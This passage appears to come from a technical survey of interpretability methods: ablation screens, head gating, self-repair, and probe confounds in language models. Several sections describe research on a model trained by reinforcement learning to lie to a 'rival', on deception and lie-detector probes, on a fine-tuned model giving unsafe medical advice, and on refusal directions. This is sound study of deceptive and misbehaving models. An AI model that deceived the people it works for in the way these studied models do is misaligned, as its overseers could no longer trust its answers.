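$$S_b(c) = D_b(c) - \max_{b' \neq b} D_{b'}(c)$$

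Suppose removing a head damages refusing by 1.2, flattering by 0.3 and adding numbers by 0.9. Its selectivity for refusing is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3. Subtracting the average of the other two categories would give 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, twice as much, even though removing the head damages addition three-quarters as much as refusing. Adding eight categories that the head doesn't affect would also raise the score based on the average to 1.08, while selectivity would stay at 0.3.

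The selectivity formula has three weaknesses. The largest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate, so selectivity falls as the battery grows, even if the model's organisation is the same. The categories must also share a scale, which is hard to achieve when one is scored by accuracy on sums and another by a judge's rating of flattery. Finally, the formula can only show that a head is selective relative to the categories the researcher included.

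### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so testing each one alone takes 1,024 runs of the battery. A more careful search removes the most damaging head, tests the others again without it, and repeats. Finding five heads this way takes about 5,120 runs. The ICML paper *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cuts this to between 100 and 400 runs by switching off many heads at once.

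If exactly one of eight heads matters, switching heads off in groups can identify it in three runs instead of eight. With the heads numbered 0 to 7, the first run switches off heads 4, 5, 6 and 7, the second switches off heads 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third switches off heads 1, 3, 5 and 7. If accuracy falls in the first and third runs but not in the second, head 5 is the one that matters.

Real screens have to cope with noise and with several important heads. Bair and colleagues assume that only a few heads matter much for a task (sparsity), and that removing several heads does about as much damage as the sum of removing each one (additivity). The results of $M$ runs then form a system of linear equations:

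$$y = \beta_0 + \Phi x + \varepsilon$$

Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in run $i$, and $\beta_0$ is the accuracy of the intact model. $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was off in run $i$ and 0 if it was on. The unknown $x_j$ is the change in accuracy that head $j$ causes when it is off, and $\varepsilon$ collects noise and any interactions between heads. With 100 equations and 1,024 unknowns, many solutions fit. The Lasso, a form of sparse regression, picks one in which most of the unknowns are zero:

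$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor predictions of the measured accuracies. The second penalises the total size of the estimated effects, which pushes small ones to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative values in $\hat{x}$ are the candidates. In theory, the number of runs needed to find $k$ heads among $N$ grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$, with a constant that depends on the problem. For five heads among 1,024, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 27.

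For school mathematics problems (the GSM8K dataset), the best setting on Llama-3.1-8B was 100 runs with 2 percent of the heads, about 20, switched off in each. Each head was therefore off in only about two runs. Bair and colleagues balanced the groups so that every head was off about equally often, which worked better than choosing heads at random. They used 100 problems for the search and the full dataset for the final test. The table gives the drop in score, in percentage points, when they switched off the top five heads. For swearing, it gives the percentage fall in the number of swear words.

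| Model | School mathematics | Writing code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.8 | 6.9 | 73.0 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.8 | 10.4 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.6 | 11.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.7 | 49.0 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5 | 34.9 | 61.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3 | 36.0 | 32.6 | 30.1 |

The average score on four general benchmarks fell by at most 3.7 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the GSM8K score by about 6 points, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Mean ablation gave similar results to zero ablation (36.3 points against 40.6 on GSM8K). So these small sets of heads are necessary for normal performance, but they are not sufficient, because a model that kept only the selected heads did poorly.

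The evidence that the heads are *specific* to a task is weaker. The general score is an average of four benchmarks, so it can hide a large fall in one of them. All four are also multiple-choice, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution, so a head that supports any long reasoning might be mistaken for a mathematics head. This is less of a concern for mathematics, because ablating the same heads lowers the score by 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic test that is also multiple-choice. The code heads have no such check, because both coding tests require written programs. The swearing results come from just 12 prompts, and their standard deviations reach 30 points.

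Bair and colleagues also conclude that larger models localise capabilities more strongly, but their results are mixed. Among the Qwen models, the largest lost the least performance on mathematics, and the smallest lost the most on code.

The list of heads is less stable than the damage. Bair and colleagues compared their results on GSM8K with those from testing each head alone. With 100 runs, the method found on average half of the top two heads and a third of the top five. With 300 runs, those averages rose to two-thirds and about half. Two heads caused most of the damage, so the other heads on the list barely mattered. Quirke's trial of random groups also recovered only some of the heads that a direct screen had found.

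The saving may also be smaller than the headline figure. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with three numbers of runs (100, 200 and 300) and three proportions of heads, and keeping the combination whose heads do the most damage when ablated. Trying all nine combinations would take 1,800 runs, more than testing every head once.

The screen also returned "universal" heads, mostly in the first two layers, which Bair and colleagues filtered out of the task lists. Without head 29 of layer 1, Llama-3.1-8B lost 81.3 points on mathematics, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general benchmarks. On one of the two coding tests, the model answered every problem with the same function that checks whether a number is prime, and on the other it repeated the backtick character. The selectivity formula would give this head 17.9 for mathematics, more than a head whose removal lowers only the mathematics score,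 by 15 points. Researchers should therefore report the drop in every category alongside the selectivity score.

### Learning a gate for every head

Bair and colleagues treat a head as either on or off. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, give every head a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They train all the gates together by gradient descent to make correct answers more probable, keeping the model's weights fixed. The method needs no contrast pairs and takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

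A gate can finish near 1 because the head helps, or because the head makes no difference and nothing pushed the gate down. To tell these apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (giving $G^+$) and once with a slight pressure towards 0 (giving $G^-$). If a head matters, its gate ends near the same value in both fits.

| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Effect of removing the head |
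|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ | little change |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.05, for example, gets an irrelevance score of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. On syntax and common-sense questions, about 64 percent of attention heads were irrelevant (a score of at least 0.5) and about 26 percent were facilitating. On mathematics, 53 percent were facilitating.

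But a head's class often changed from one seed to the next. On syntax, between 68 and 73 percent of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5 percent were facilitating in all ten. Classes were more stable on mathematics, where 18 to 38 percent of heads were facilitating in all ten fits. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The set found by a single fit may therefore be one of several that work, so a census based on gates should report how often each head keeps its class across fits.

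A contrastive version learns gates that preserve one form of a task and destroy another. Nam and colleagues used it to separate following a written instruction from working out the task from examples. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. For turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy was originally 98 percent with either examples or instructions. Gates meant to preserve the use of examples left it at 92 percent with examples and 0 percent with instructions. Gates meant to preserve instruction-following worked less well, because they cut accuracy to 0 percent with examples, as intended, but also to 21 percent with instructions.

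### From 1,008 units to 17 heads

When a researcher has two versions of a model, the replacement value can come from the other version's run on the same prompt. One exploratory experiment used this to look for the source of a behaviour that fine-tuning had introduced. It compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy whose extra training made it give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 slices of feed-forward blocks, 1,008 units in total, and narrowed them down in four steps:

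1. Rank all the units by how much the fine-tuning changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Copy each unit's activations from the original model into the bad one, and keep the units that clearly shift its choices towards safe answers.
3. Test the remaining units on general science questions, to catch any that only disturb the model.
4. Add units to a set one at a time, keeping each one only if the set improves and the science score stays within a limit.

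The search stopped at 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19. With the original model's activations in those heads, the bad model gave safe answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions, compared with 3 before the change and 30 for the original model. Unsafe answers fell from 29 to 1. On a multiple-choice test, the 17 heads had about five times the effect of 17 random units.

The result comes from one fine-tuned model, one random seed and one language model as judge. With only 36 questions, a success rate of 75 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 59 and 86 percent. The copied activations also shifted the model's scores on the science questions, although its accuracy stayed at 100 percent, so part of the effect may not be specific to medicine. The first step is also questionable, because the size of a unit's weight change had a slightly negative correlation (−0.167) with its effect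 on behaviour. The 808 units the researcher discarded in that step may therefore have included important ones. A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B stopped at 5 units and seemed to fail until the researcher loosened the limit in step 4. It then found 14 units and raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30.

### Why removing an important head may do little damage

All of these screens assume that an important component leaves a visible gap. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later layer often compensated. Researchers now call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads by comparing two quantities. One is the change in the head's direct effect, which is its direct logit attribution for the correct next token. The other is the actual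 change in that token's logit after the ablation:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit rose after the ablation.

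Some of it is a by-product of arithmetic. Before its final step, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that reflects the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller too, and everything that remains counts for more. If the head is in the last layer and nothing else responds to the change, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

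If the original logit is 15, a head contributed 0.5 of it, and the factor shrinks by 2 percent, then $S/S'$ is about 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, and more than half of the head's contribution seems to have made no difference. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling can offset around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation changes the size of the stream most, which is one reason they advise against it.

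Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is cancellation that already happens in the intact model and that the ablation only reveals. On this account, 0.3 accurately measures how much the output depends on the head, and 1.0 overstates it.

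Removing heads one at a time can also miss those that act as backups. GPT-2 Small can finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and a few heads do most of the copying of the name. If a researcher removes them, other heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether a screen could find eight backup heads that earlier research had identified. Ranking heads by the damage from removing each one alone gave a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the study removed the three main heads first and ranked the others by how much more damage their removal now caused, the score rose to 0.94.

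Screens that use random groups can also miss heads that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two heads can do a job alone, so accuracy falls by 40 points only when both are off. If each of 100 runs switches off 20 of 1,024 heads, the chance that any run includes both is under 4 percent, so both heads would appear useless in nearly every screen. ProxySPEX, another method of sparse recovery, estimates interactions between heads as well as their separate effects. When Bair and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, they could search only 96 heads, using 500 runs. Switching off the mathematics heads it found did about as much damage as switching off those that their own method found among all 1,024 heads with 300 runs.

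### When general damage looks specific

Ablation can also make a component seem more specialised than it is. Some abilities break easily, so when removing a component disturbs the whole model, the damage may show up first in the scores for one behaviour. Accuracy scores don't show how the answers became wrong. Two groups of researchers have instead scored damaged models for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a brain injury.

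In the preprint *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each time, they set 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of one weight matrix in one layer to zero, using either one of the four attention matrices or one of the three feed-forward matrices. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a clinical test adapted for written text, and another language model checked each answer for 21 symptoms. This gave 112,426 scored outputs, or 44,527 without repeats.

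Feed-forward damage produced at least one symptom in 59.4 percent of answers and attention damage in 56.8 percent, so an overall error rate would hardly distinguish them. The mix of symptoms differed more. Feed-forward damage more often caused vague meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and word form. Damage to early layers caused more problems with grammar and meaning, and damage to later-middle layers caused more problems with fluency and word form. The difference between attention and feed-forward damage is small, about 3.7 percentage points across the whole symptom profile, but it recurred in all three families. An appendix to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports similar results with average weights in place of zeros, but this is a weak test because the average weight in a matrix is itself close to zero. In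 a model of 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer caused no detectable symptoms.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) reversed the procedure by choosing a symptom pattern first and then searching for heads whose removal would cause it. The targets were aphasia in general, Broca's aphasia (broken, effortful grammar) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little sense). The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia, and on examples of ordinary machine gibberish. In each of 11 models, they ranked heads by how much removing each one made the model's retelling of *Cinderella*, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resemble the target. They removed heads in that order until the classifier's probability for the target passed 50 percent, then restored any whose removal wasn't needed.

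The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, but this is weak evidence for separate sets of grammar heads and meaning heads. The Broca and Wernicke sets overlapped heavily. In the median case, 54 percent of the smaller set was also in the larger. When the damaged models answered new prompts, only 1 of 184 answers showed the intended type. The models did get worse on those prompts, with the median score on short questions about comprehension and repetition falling from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. The heads were therefore important for language in general, but the specific pattern was limited to the one answer that had guided the search. The search could succeed anyway because, with hundreds of heads to choose from and only one text to shape, it will often find some combination that fits.

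New prompts expose this kind of error only if they also vary the format. In Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, Bair and colleagues looked for heads that support hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. They found one or two that mattered for all three subjects, and removing one of them lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to about the 25 percent expected from guessing. Its removal did as much damage on MMLU, a benchmark of ordinary academic knowledge that also uses four-option questions, but hardly changed results on other benchmarks. The heads seem to be needed for the multiple-choice format. If the battery's only four-option questions had been about hazardous subjects, it would have recorded them as heads for hazardous knowledge.

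## Does the map show the behaviour or only the topic?

A battery of prompts confounds topic with behaviour if the model refuses every prompt about weapons and answers every prompt about tax. To separate them, the battery also needs questions about weapons that the model answers and questions about tax that it refuses.

The figures below are invented. Each is the average activation of one head.

| Head | Weapons, refused | Weapons, answered | Tax, refused | Tax, answered |
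|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A battery that contains only the first and last groups gives all three heads the same gap, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With all four groups, the researcher can measure the effect of topic while behaviour stays the same, and the effect of behaviour while topic stays the same:

$$E_{\text{topic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{wr} - a_{tr}) + (a_{wa} - a_{ta})\big], \qquad E_{\text{behaviour}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{wr} - a_{wa}) + (a_{tr} - a_{ta})\big]$$

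Here $w$ and $t$ stand for weapons and tax, and $r$ and $a$ for refused and answered. Head P has a topic effect of 0.7 and a behaviour effect of 0.1, so it mostly detects weapons. Head Q has a topic effect of 0.1 and a behaviour effect of 0.7. The two effects always add up to the gap in the confounded battery, so the gap alone cannot identify either of them. Head R scores 0.4 on both effects, but it is active only when the model refuses a question about weapons. The two effects don't show this, so a census should report all four averages.

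Anything else that differs between the refused and the answered prompts causes the same problem. Harmful requests may be longer than harmless ones, so that a head sensitive to position separates them. If most refusals come from Chinese prompts and most answers from English ones, a head that responds to Chinese characters will look like a refusal head. Wording matters too. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), training deception probes on text in varied styles raised their scores on unseen styles by about 0.06, in models of 4 and 27 billion parameters, so the original probes had probably relied on style to some extent. The format of the answer can mislead as well, as it did in the search for hazardous knowledge by Bair and colleagues. (Controls that require the same answer in both conditions deal with part of that problem.)

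### When two labels never disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to show how badly a confounded battery can mislead. The prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A speaker then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The ally and rival prompts differ by one word. Each prompt also sets a fresh code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter always means the same answer.

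With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could be detecting either one, and there is no way to tell which from its training data. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposite, so each prediction the same probe makes matches only one of them.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to the rival in every test. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally prompts scored 0.006 on rival prompts, averaged over three training runs. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every example whose true value is 1 below every example whose true value is 0. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

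The ally-only probe did not always follow the prescribed answer, either. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that had learned to give every rival the same fixed answer, it scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Two probes for one Llama model were both perfect on held-out ally prompts, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival prompts. The held-out test did not reveal this difference because its prompts had the same confound as the training prompts, as in the cross-validation of the Bloom questions.

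The probe trained on both kinds of prompt also had more training examples, about 700 against 350. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers of examples, so the experiment shows that the bit was still readable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a copy of that input.

Lie detectors have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) considers three things a detector might track instead of lying: how likely a statement is, which persona the model has adopted, and whether the model is following instructions. The paper's training set includes factual questions where the instructions call for a false answer. All three models tested gave that false answer more than 99 percent of the combined probability of the two candidate answers. A probe that tracked only how likely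 an answer was would classify these false answers as true.

### Why a small battery fits any labels

A linear probe can also fit meaningless labels if the battery is small. Fitting the labels requires weights $w$ that give a positive score to each activation $x_i$ with one label and a negative score to each with the other. With $N$ prompts and $d$ coordinates, that is $N$ conditions on $d$ unknowns. If $N$ is no larger than $d$, and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, $Xw = y$ has an exact solution for every choice of labels $y$.

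The information theorist Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more prompts. There are $2^N$ ways to give $N$ points one of two labels. As Cover and Efron later restated the result, if the points are in general position (without any special alignment), a flat boundary through the origin can separate exactly $C(N,d)$ of these labellings, where

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

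One can prove the formula by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the existing points remains separable with at least one label for the new point. It is separable with both labels only if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, and requiring this reduces the dimension by one. So $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and the formula follows.

A constant term, which lets a probe's boundary miss the origin, counts as one extra dimension, so $d$ is 3 for points on a sheet of paper. A straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points that are not in a row, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of the corners of a square. It fails on the two labellings that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

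Half of all labellings are separable when there are twice as many prompts as dimensions ($N = 2d$), and with many dimensions the share drops abruptly around that point. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, implies that with 4,096 dimensions a random labelling of 8,000 prompts is separable about 98 percent of the time, and one of 8,400 prompts about 1 percent of the time. Most batteries have a few dozen to about a thousand prompts, so a probe on a whole layer can reach perfect training accuracy whatever the labels are. A probe on a single head can fit fewer labellings, because a head in Llama-3.1-8B writes into only 128 dimensions of the stream. That is enough to separate any labelling of 128 prompts but practically none of the labellings of 1,000.

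### Political content, food and shuffled labels

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) measured the size of this problem in models that people study. The single-author preprint covers nine models of 3.8 to 9.4 billion parameters from five developers. The probes used 48 prompts. Half were about subjects the Chinese Communist Party treats as sensitive: Tiananmen, Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and the party, Hong Kong, and COVID. The other half were matched questions about other subjects. At each of about a dozen layers per model, Frank trained a ridge probe on the last token's activation, which has 4,096 coordinates in models such as Qwen3-8B.

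The probes separated the two halves with 100 percent accuracy at every probed layer of every model. This accuracy alone does not show that the models have a dedicated detector for political sensitivity, because probes can do equally well on distinctions that have nothing to do with censorship. Frank trained null probes on three such distinctions, with eight prompts on each side: food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music. These probes also reached 100 percent at all 12 probed layers in Qwen3-8B, and the result was the same in Microsoft's Phi-4.

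The null probes had only 16 prompts each, which makes them easier to fit than the political probe. A stricter comparison used the original 48 prompts and shuffled their labels at random 200 times. Training accuracy in Qwen3-8B was still 100 percent from layer 3 onwards. Cover's argument predicts this, because a probe can fit any of the roughly 281 trillion ways to label 48 points in 4,096 dimensions.

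Testing on unseen prompts removes this effect. When Frank trained on five-sixths of the prompts and tested on the rest, accuracy fell to about 50 percent for probes trained on shuffled labels, while probes for the real labels scored between 73 and 100 percent across eight models. In a held-out category test, Frank then trained each probe on five of the six sensitive subjects and their controls, and tested it on the sixth. Mean accuracy was between 93.8 and 100 percent, with three models at 100. A probe that has learned only the word "Tiananmen" can't do this, so the subjects must have something in common in the models' activations.

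These percentages are less precise than they look. The paper lists test groups of 2 to 8 prompts, which add up to 24 rather than 48. It also reports a score of 87.5 percent for Xinjiang, which is impossible with the four prompts listed for that group. Doubling every group fixes both problems. Even then, Hong Kong and COVID would have four prompts each, and guessing would get all four in a group right one time in 16. The best and worst models would differ by three or four prompts.

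Frank also chose which layer to report after seeing the results, picking the one with the highest held-out accuracy. As a check, the paper gives average accuracy over a fixed band of middle-to-late layers. For six models, the averages were within 6 points of the best layer. But accuracy fell from 94.8 to 78.8 percent for GLM-4-9B and from 99.0 to 83.3 percent for Phi-4-mini, so much of the headline figure for those two models depends on the choice of layer.

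The probes' labels record what a prompt is about, not how the model replies. Passing the held-out test shows that the sensitive subjects share a concept, but that concept may not be sensitivity. The controls are about subjects other than the party, so unless many of them also concern China, the shared concept could be China itself. Uncontroversial questions about Chinese cooking or geography would help rule that out.

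Frank's data on behaviour show that the concept does little to determine the reply. Human reviewers read the answers of four models to sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B used the party's framing in 94 percent of its answers, while GLM-4-9B was factually accurate in 88 percent. Their held-out probe scores at the best layer, 99.0 and 94.8 percent respectively, do not reveal this difference. Replies also varied with language: GLM-Z1-9B answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused three or four of 16 in Chinese (the paper gives both counts). Frank also intervened on the activations to test whether they affect the answers, which provides a separate kind of evidence.

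### Specialist features and surface form

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without category labels, but the confound can still enter when researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature that fires only on "+" and "=" will look like a mathematics feature until researchers test it on sums written out in words.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this in GPT-2 Small and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. It used 688 texts in seven categories, including mathematics, Python code and formal writing. Most ideas appeared in three forms, such as a formula, a spoken version and a sentence of prose. The author looked for specialist features, which fire strongly on one kind of text and rarely on others, and compared those for different forms of the same topic.

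The measure of overlap was Jaccard similarity, the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets, and two sets of ten features with three in common score 3/17, or about 0.18. Different forms of the same topic had a mean overlap of 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2. In about a third of the 19 comparisons, the two forms shared no specialists. The author concludes that specialists mainly detect syntax rather than meaning.

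The whole set of active features grouped texts by topic, even though the most specialised features mostly followed form. In GPT-2 Small, texts on the same topic in different forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.503, against 0.137 for texts on different topics. In Gemma 2 the figures were 0.825 and 0.695. (The post gives slightly different numbers elsewhere.) The grouping in Gemma 2 appeared only at the last of the four layers examined.

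The low overlap is convincing evidence against purely semantic specialists, which would score close to 1. It is weaker evidence for purely syntactic ones. Two small random sets from a dictionary of many thousands of features would share almost nothing, so 0.18 may be well above chance. One category also used French, German and Spanish as its three forms, which makes a low overlap likely. The author claims only moderate confidence in the method.

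Neither result concerns behaviour, which is a problem for a census. A table of specialist features could map notation instead, and a table based on whole activation patterns could map topic. When the author switched specialist features off, the output changed in only 2 of 12 mathematics conditions and 4 of 32 others in Gemma 2. The experts of a mixture-of-experts model may also divide text by topic, so the same question applies to them.

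### Harmfulness without refusal, and refusal without harmfulness

Researchers have come closest to filling all four cells for refusal. Zhao and colleagues crossed harmfulness with refusal, and the most informative of their four groups is the harmless prompts that the models refused. Many of these contain alarming words, as in "how to kill the lights in my room?", so they should have looked harmful if the activations reflected only vocabulary. Instead, their activations at the end of the message mostly resembled those of the harmless prompts that the models accepted. They came to resemble those of the refused harmful prompts only at the end of the template.

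However, the ordinary harmless prompts came from a general instruction dataset, and the harmless prompts that models tend to refuse came from a purpose-built test set. Some of the grouping may therefore reflect differences in style between the datasets.

Zhao and colleagues also computed a direction for each concept. The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, measured at the end of the message. The refusal direction is the average on refused prompts minus the average on accepted ones, measured at the end of the template. In Llama-2 the two had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Adding either one to the activations of harmless prompts could make Llama-3-8B refuse them, with refusal rates of up to 94 percent for the harmfulness direction and 100 percent for the refusal direction. Based on these results alone, the two directions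 could still be two ways of producing the same behaviour.

To separate them, the team reversed the usual link between harm and the word "No". They added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless prompts, where the correct reply was "No", adding the harmfulness direction moved the reply towards "Certainly", as if the prompt had become harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the reply at "No". The ordinary battery could not have shown this difference, because its harmful prompts normally go together with negative replies.

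Another of their results suggests that harmfulness is more closely tied to topic than refusal is. The harmfulness direction varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal direction did. A census that labels its prompts "harmful" and "harmless" and calls the column "refusing" could therefore be mapping several dangerous subjects instead of refusal.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to separate behaviour from topic is to cross every topic with every behaviour, but the number of prompts grows quickly. Two topics and two behaviours make four cells. Adding two kinds of wording, two lengths, two languages and two answer formats makes 64 cells, or 1,280 prompts at 20 per cell. Researchers can use fewer prompts by crossing only the factors they suspect most and balancing the others across groups, but they may miss a combination that matters.

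Some cells are also hard to fill because the researcher doesn't control which prompts the model refuses. The model will rarely refuse an ordinary question about tax, so a researcher might add requests for help with tax fraud. This separates refusal from weapons but not from harm. Separating refusal from harm requires harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, and both are rare with well-trained models. Jayabahu's solution was to prescribe the answer and change one word, which gives clean pairs but tests the model on an artificial game.

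Null probes and shuffled labels need at most a few dozen extra prompts and a little computing time. They show how much accuracy a probe can reach without a real signal. They don't reveal a topic confound, though, because a probe that perfectly detects the topic of weapons will beat shuffled labels on unseen prompts just as easily as one that detects refusal.

Control tasks have a similar gap. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes the construction for parts of speech in two steps. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might become an adverb, and then relabels the whole text accordingly. A second probe trains on these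 labels, and the difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity (a separate idea from the selectivity of a component):

$$\text{probe selectivity} = \text{Acc}_{\text{task}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{control}}$$

In a battery that confounds refusal with topic, a probe that detects weapons would have high selectivity for "refusal", because randomising the labels removes their link with topic along with everything else. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore claims too much for such batteries when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property in question.

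The opposite error is also possible, where a control task makes a selective method look unselective. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48 percent on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The control task gives each word a random label, and a method can learn that label from the activations because they identify the word. The control score therefore reflected the model's representations as well as the probe.

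A control task is more useful when it targets a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by a mean of 0.284 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

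A census could do the same with topic. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of weapons prompts and 20 percent of tax prompts. A probe that detects only weapons will predict refusal with 80 percent accuracy. If the researcher shuffles the refusal labels within each topic, the probe will still score about 80 percent, which shows that it detects only topic. This control needs no new prompts, but it works only if the model both refuses and answers within each topic. The researcher must also suspect the right confound in advance.

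Another control is to change the model. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise a text's genre from the activations of Mistral-7B, and compared them with probes on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes on the trained model did better, reaching 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) on text that a language model had written for the study and 0.71 on a collection of real web pages with more, and more similar, categories. This shows that training made genre easier to detect from the activations, but not that the probes detect genre rather than vocabulary or subject, because training also improves how a model represents those.

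Testing on held-out topics requires more material, because a battery needs several topics, each with enough prompts to give a stable score, and every probe has to train without one of them. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the held-out topic may use different vocabulary. The labels must describe behaviour. Frank's probes learned "sensitive" and "not sensitive" from five subjects and recognised the sixth. A behavioural version would learn "refused" and "answered" from prompts within five subjects, then separate refusals from answers within the sixth, where knowing the subject doesn't help.

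Finally, researchers can keep the prompt fixed and sort the replies by what the model did. Chat models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a borderline prompt will sometimes get a refusal and sometimes an answer. The prompt's topic, wording, length and language are then identical in both groups. But the activations up to the end of the prompt are identical too, because a transformer computes them before it generates any of the reply. The groups can differ only from the first word of the reply onwards, when the activations already reflect what the model has written. Rare behaviours also require many samples. If the model refuses a prompt 2 percent of the time, collecting ten refusals takes about 500 replies.

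One way around this is to sample several replies to each of many prompts on a single topic and record the share of each prompt's replies that are refusals. The researcher can then check whether a head's activation at the end of the prompt rises with that share. This measures the activation before the model starts to reply, but it brings back a little of the confound because the prompts again differ in wording.

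## Would other prompts or settings give the same map?

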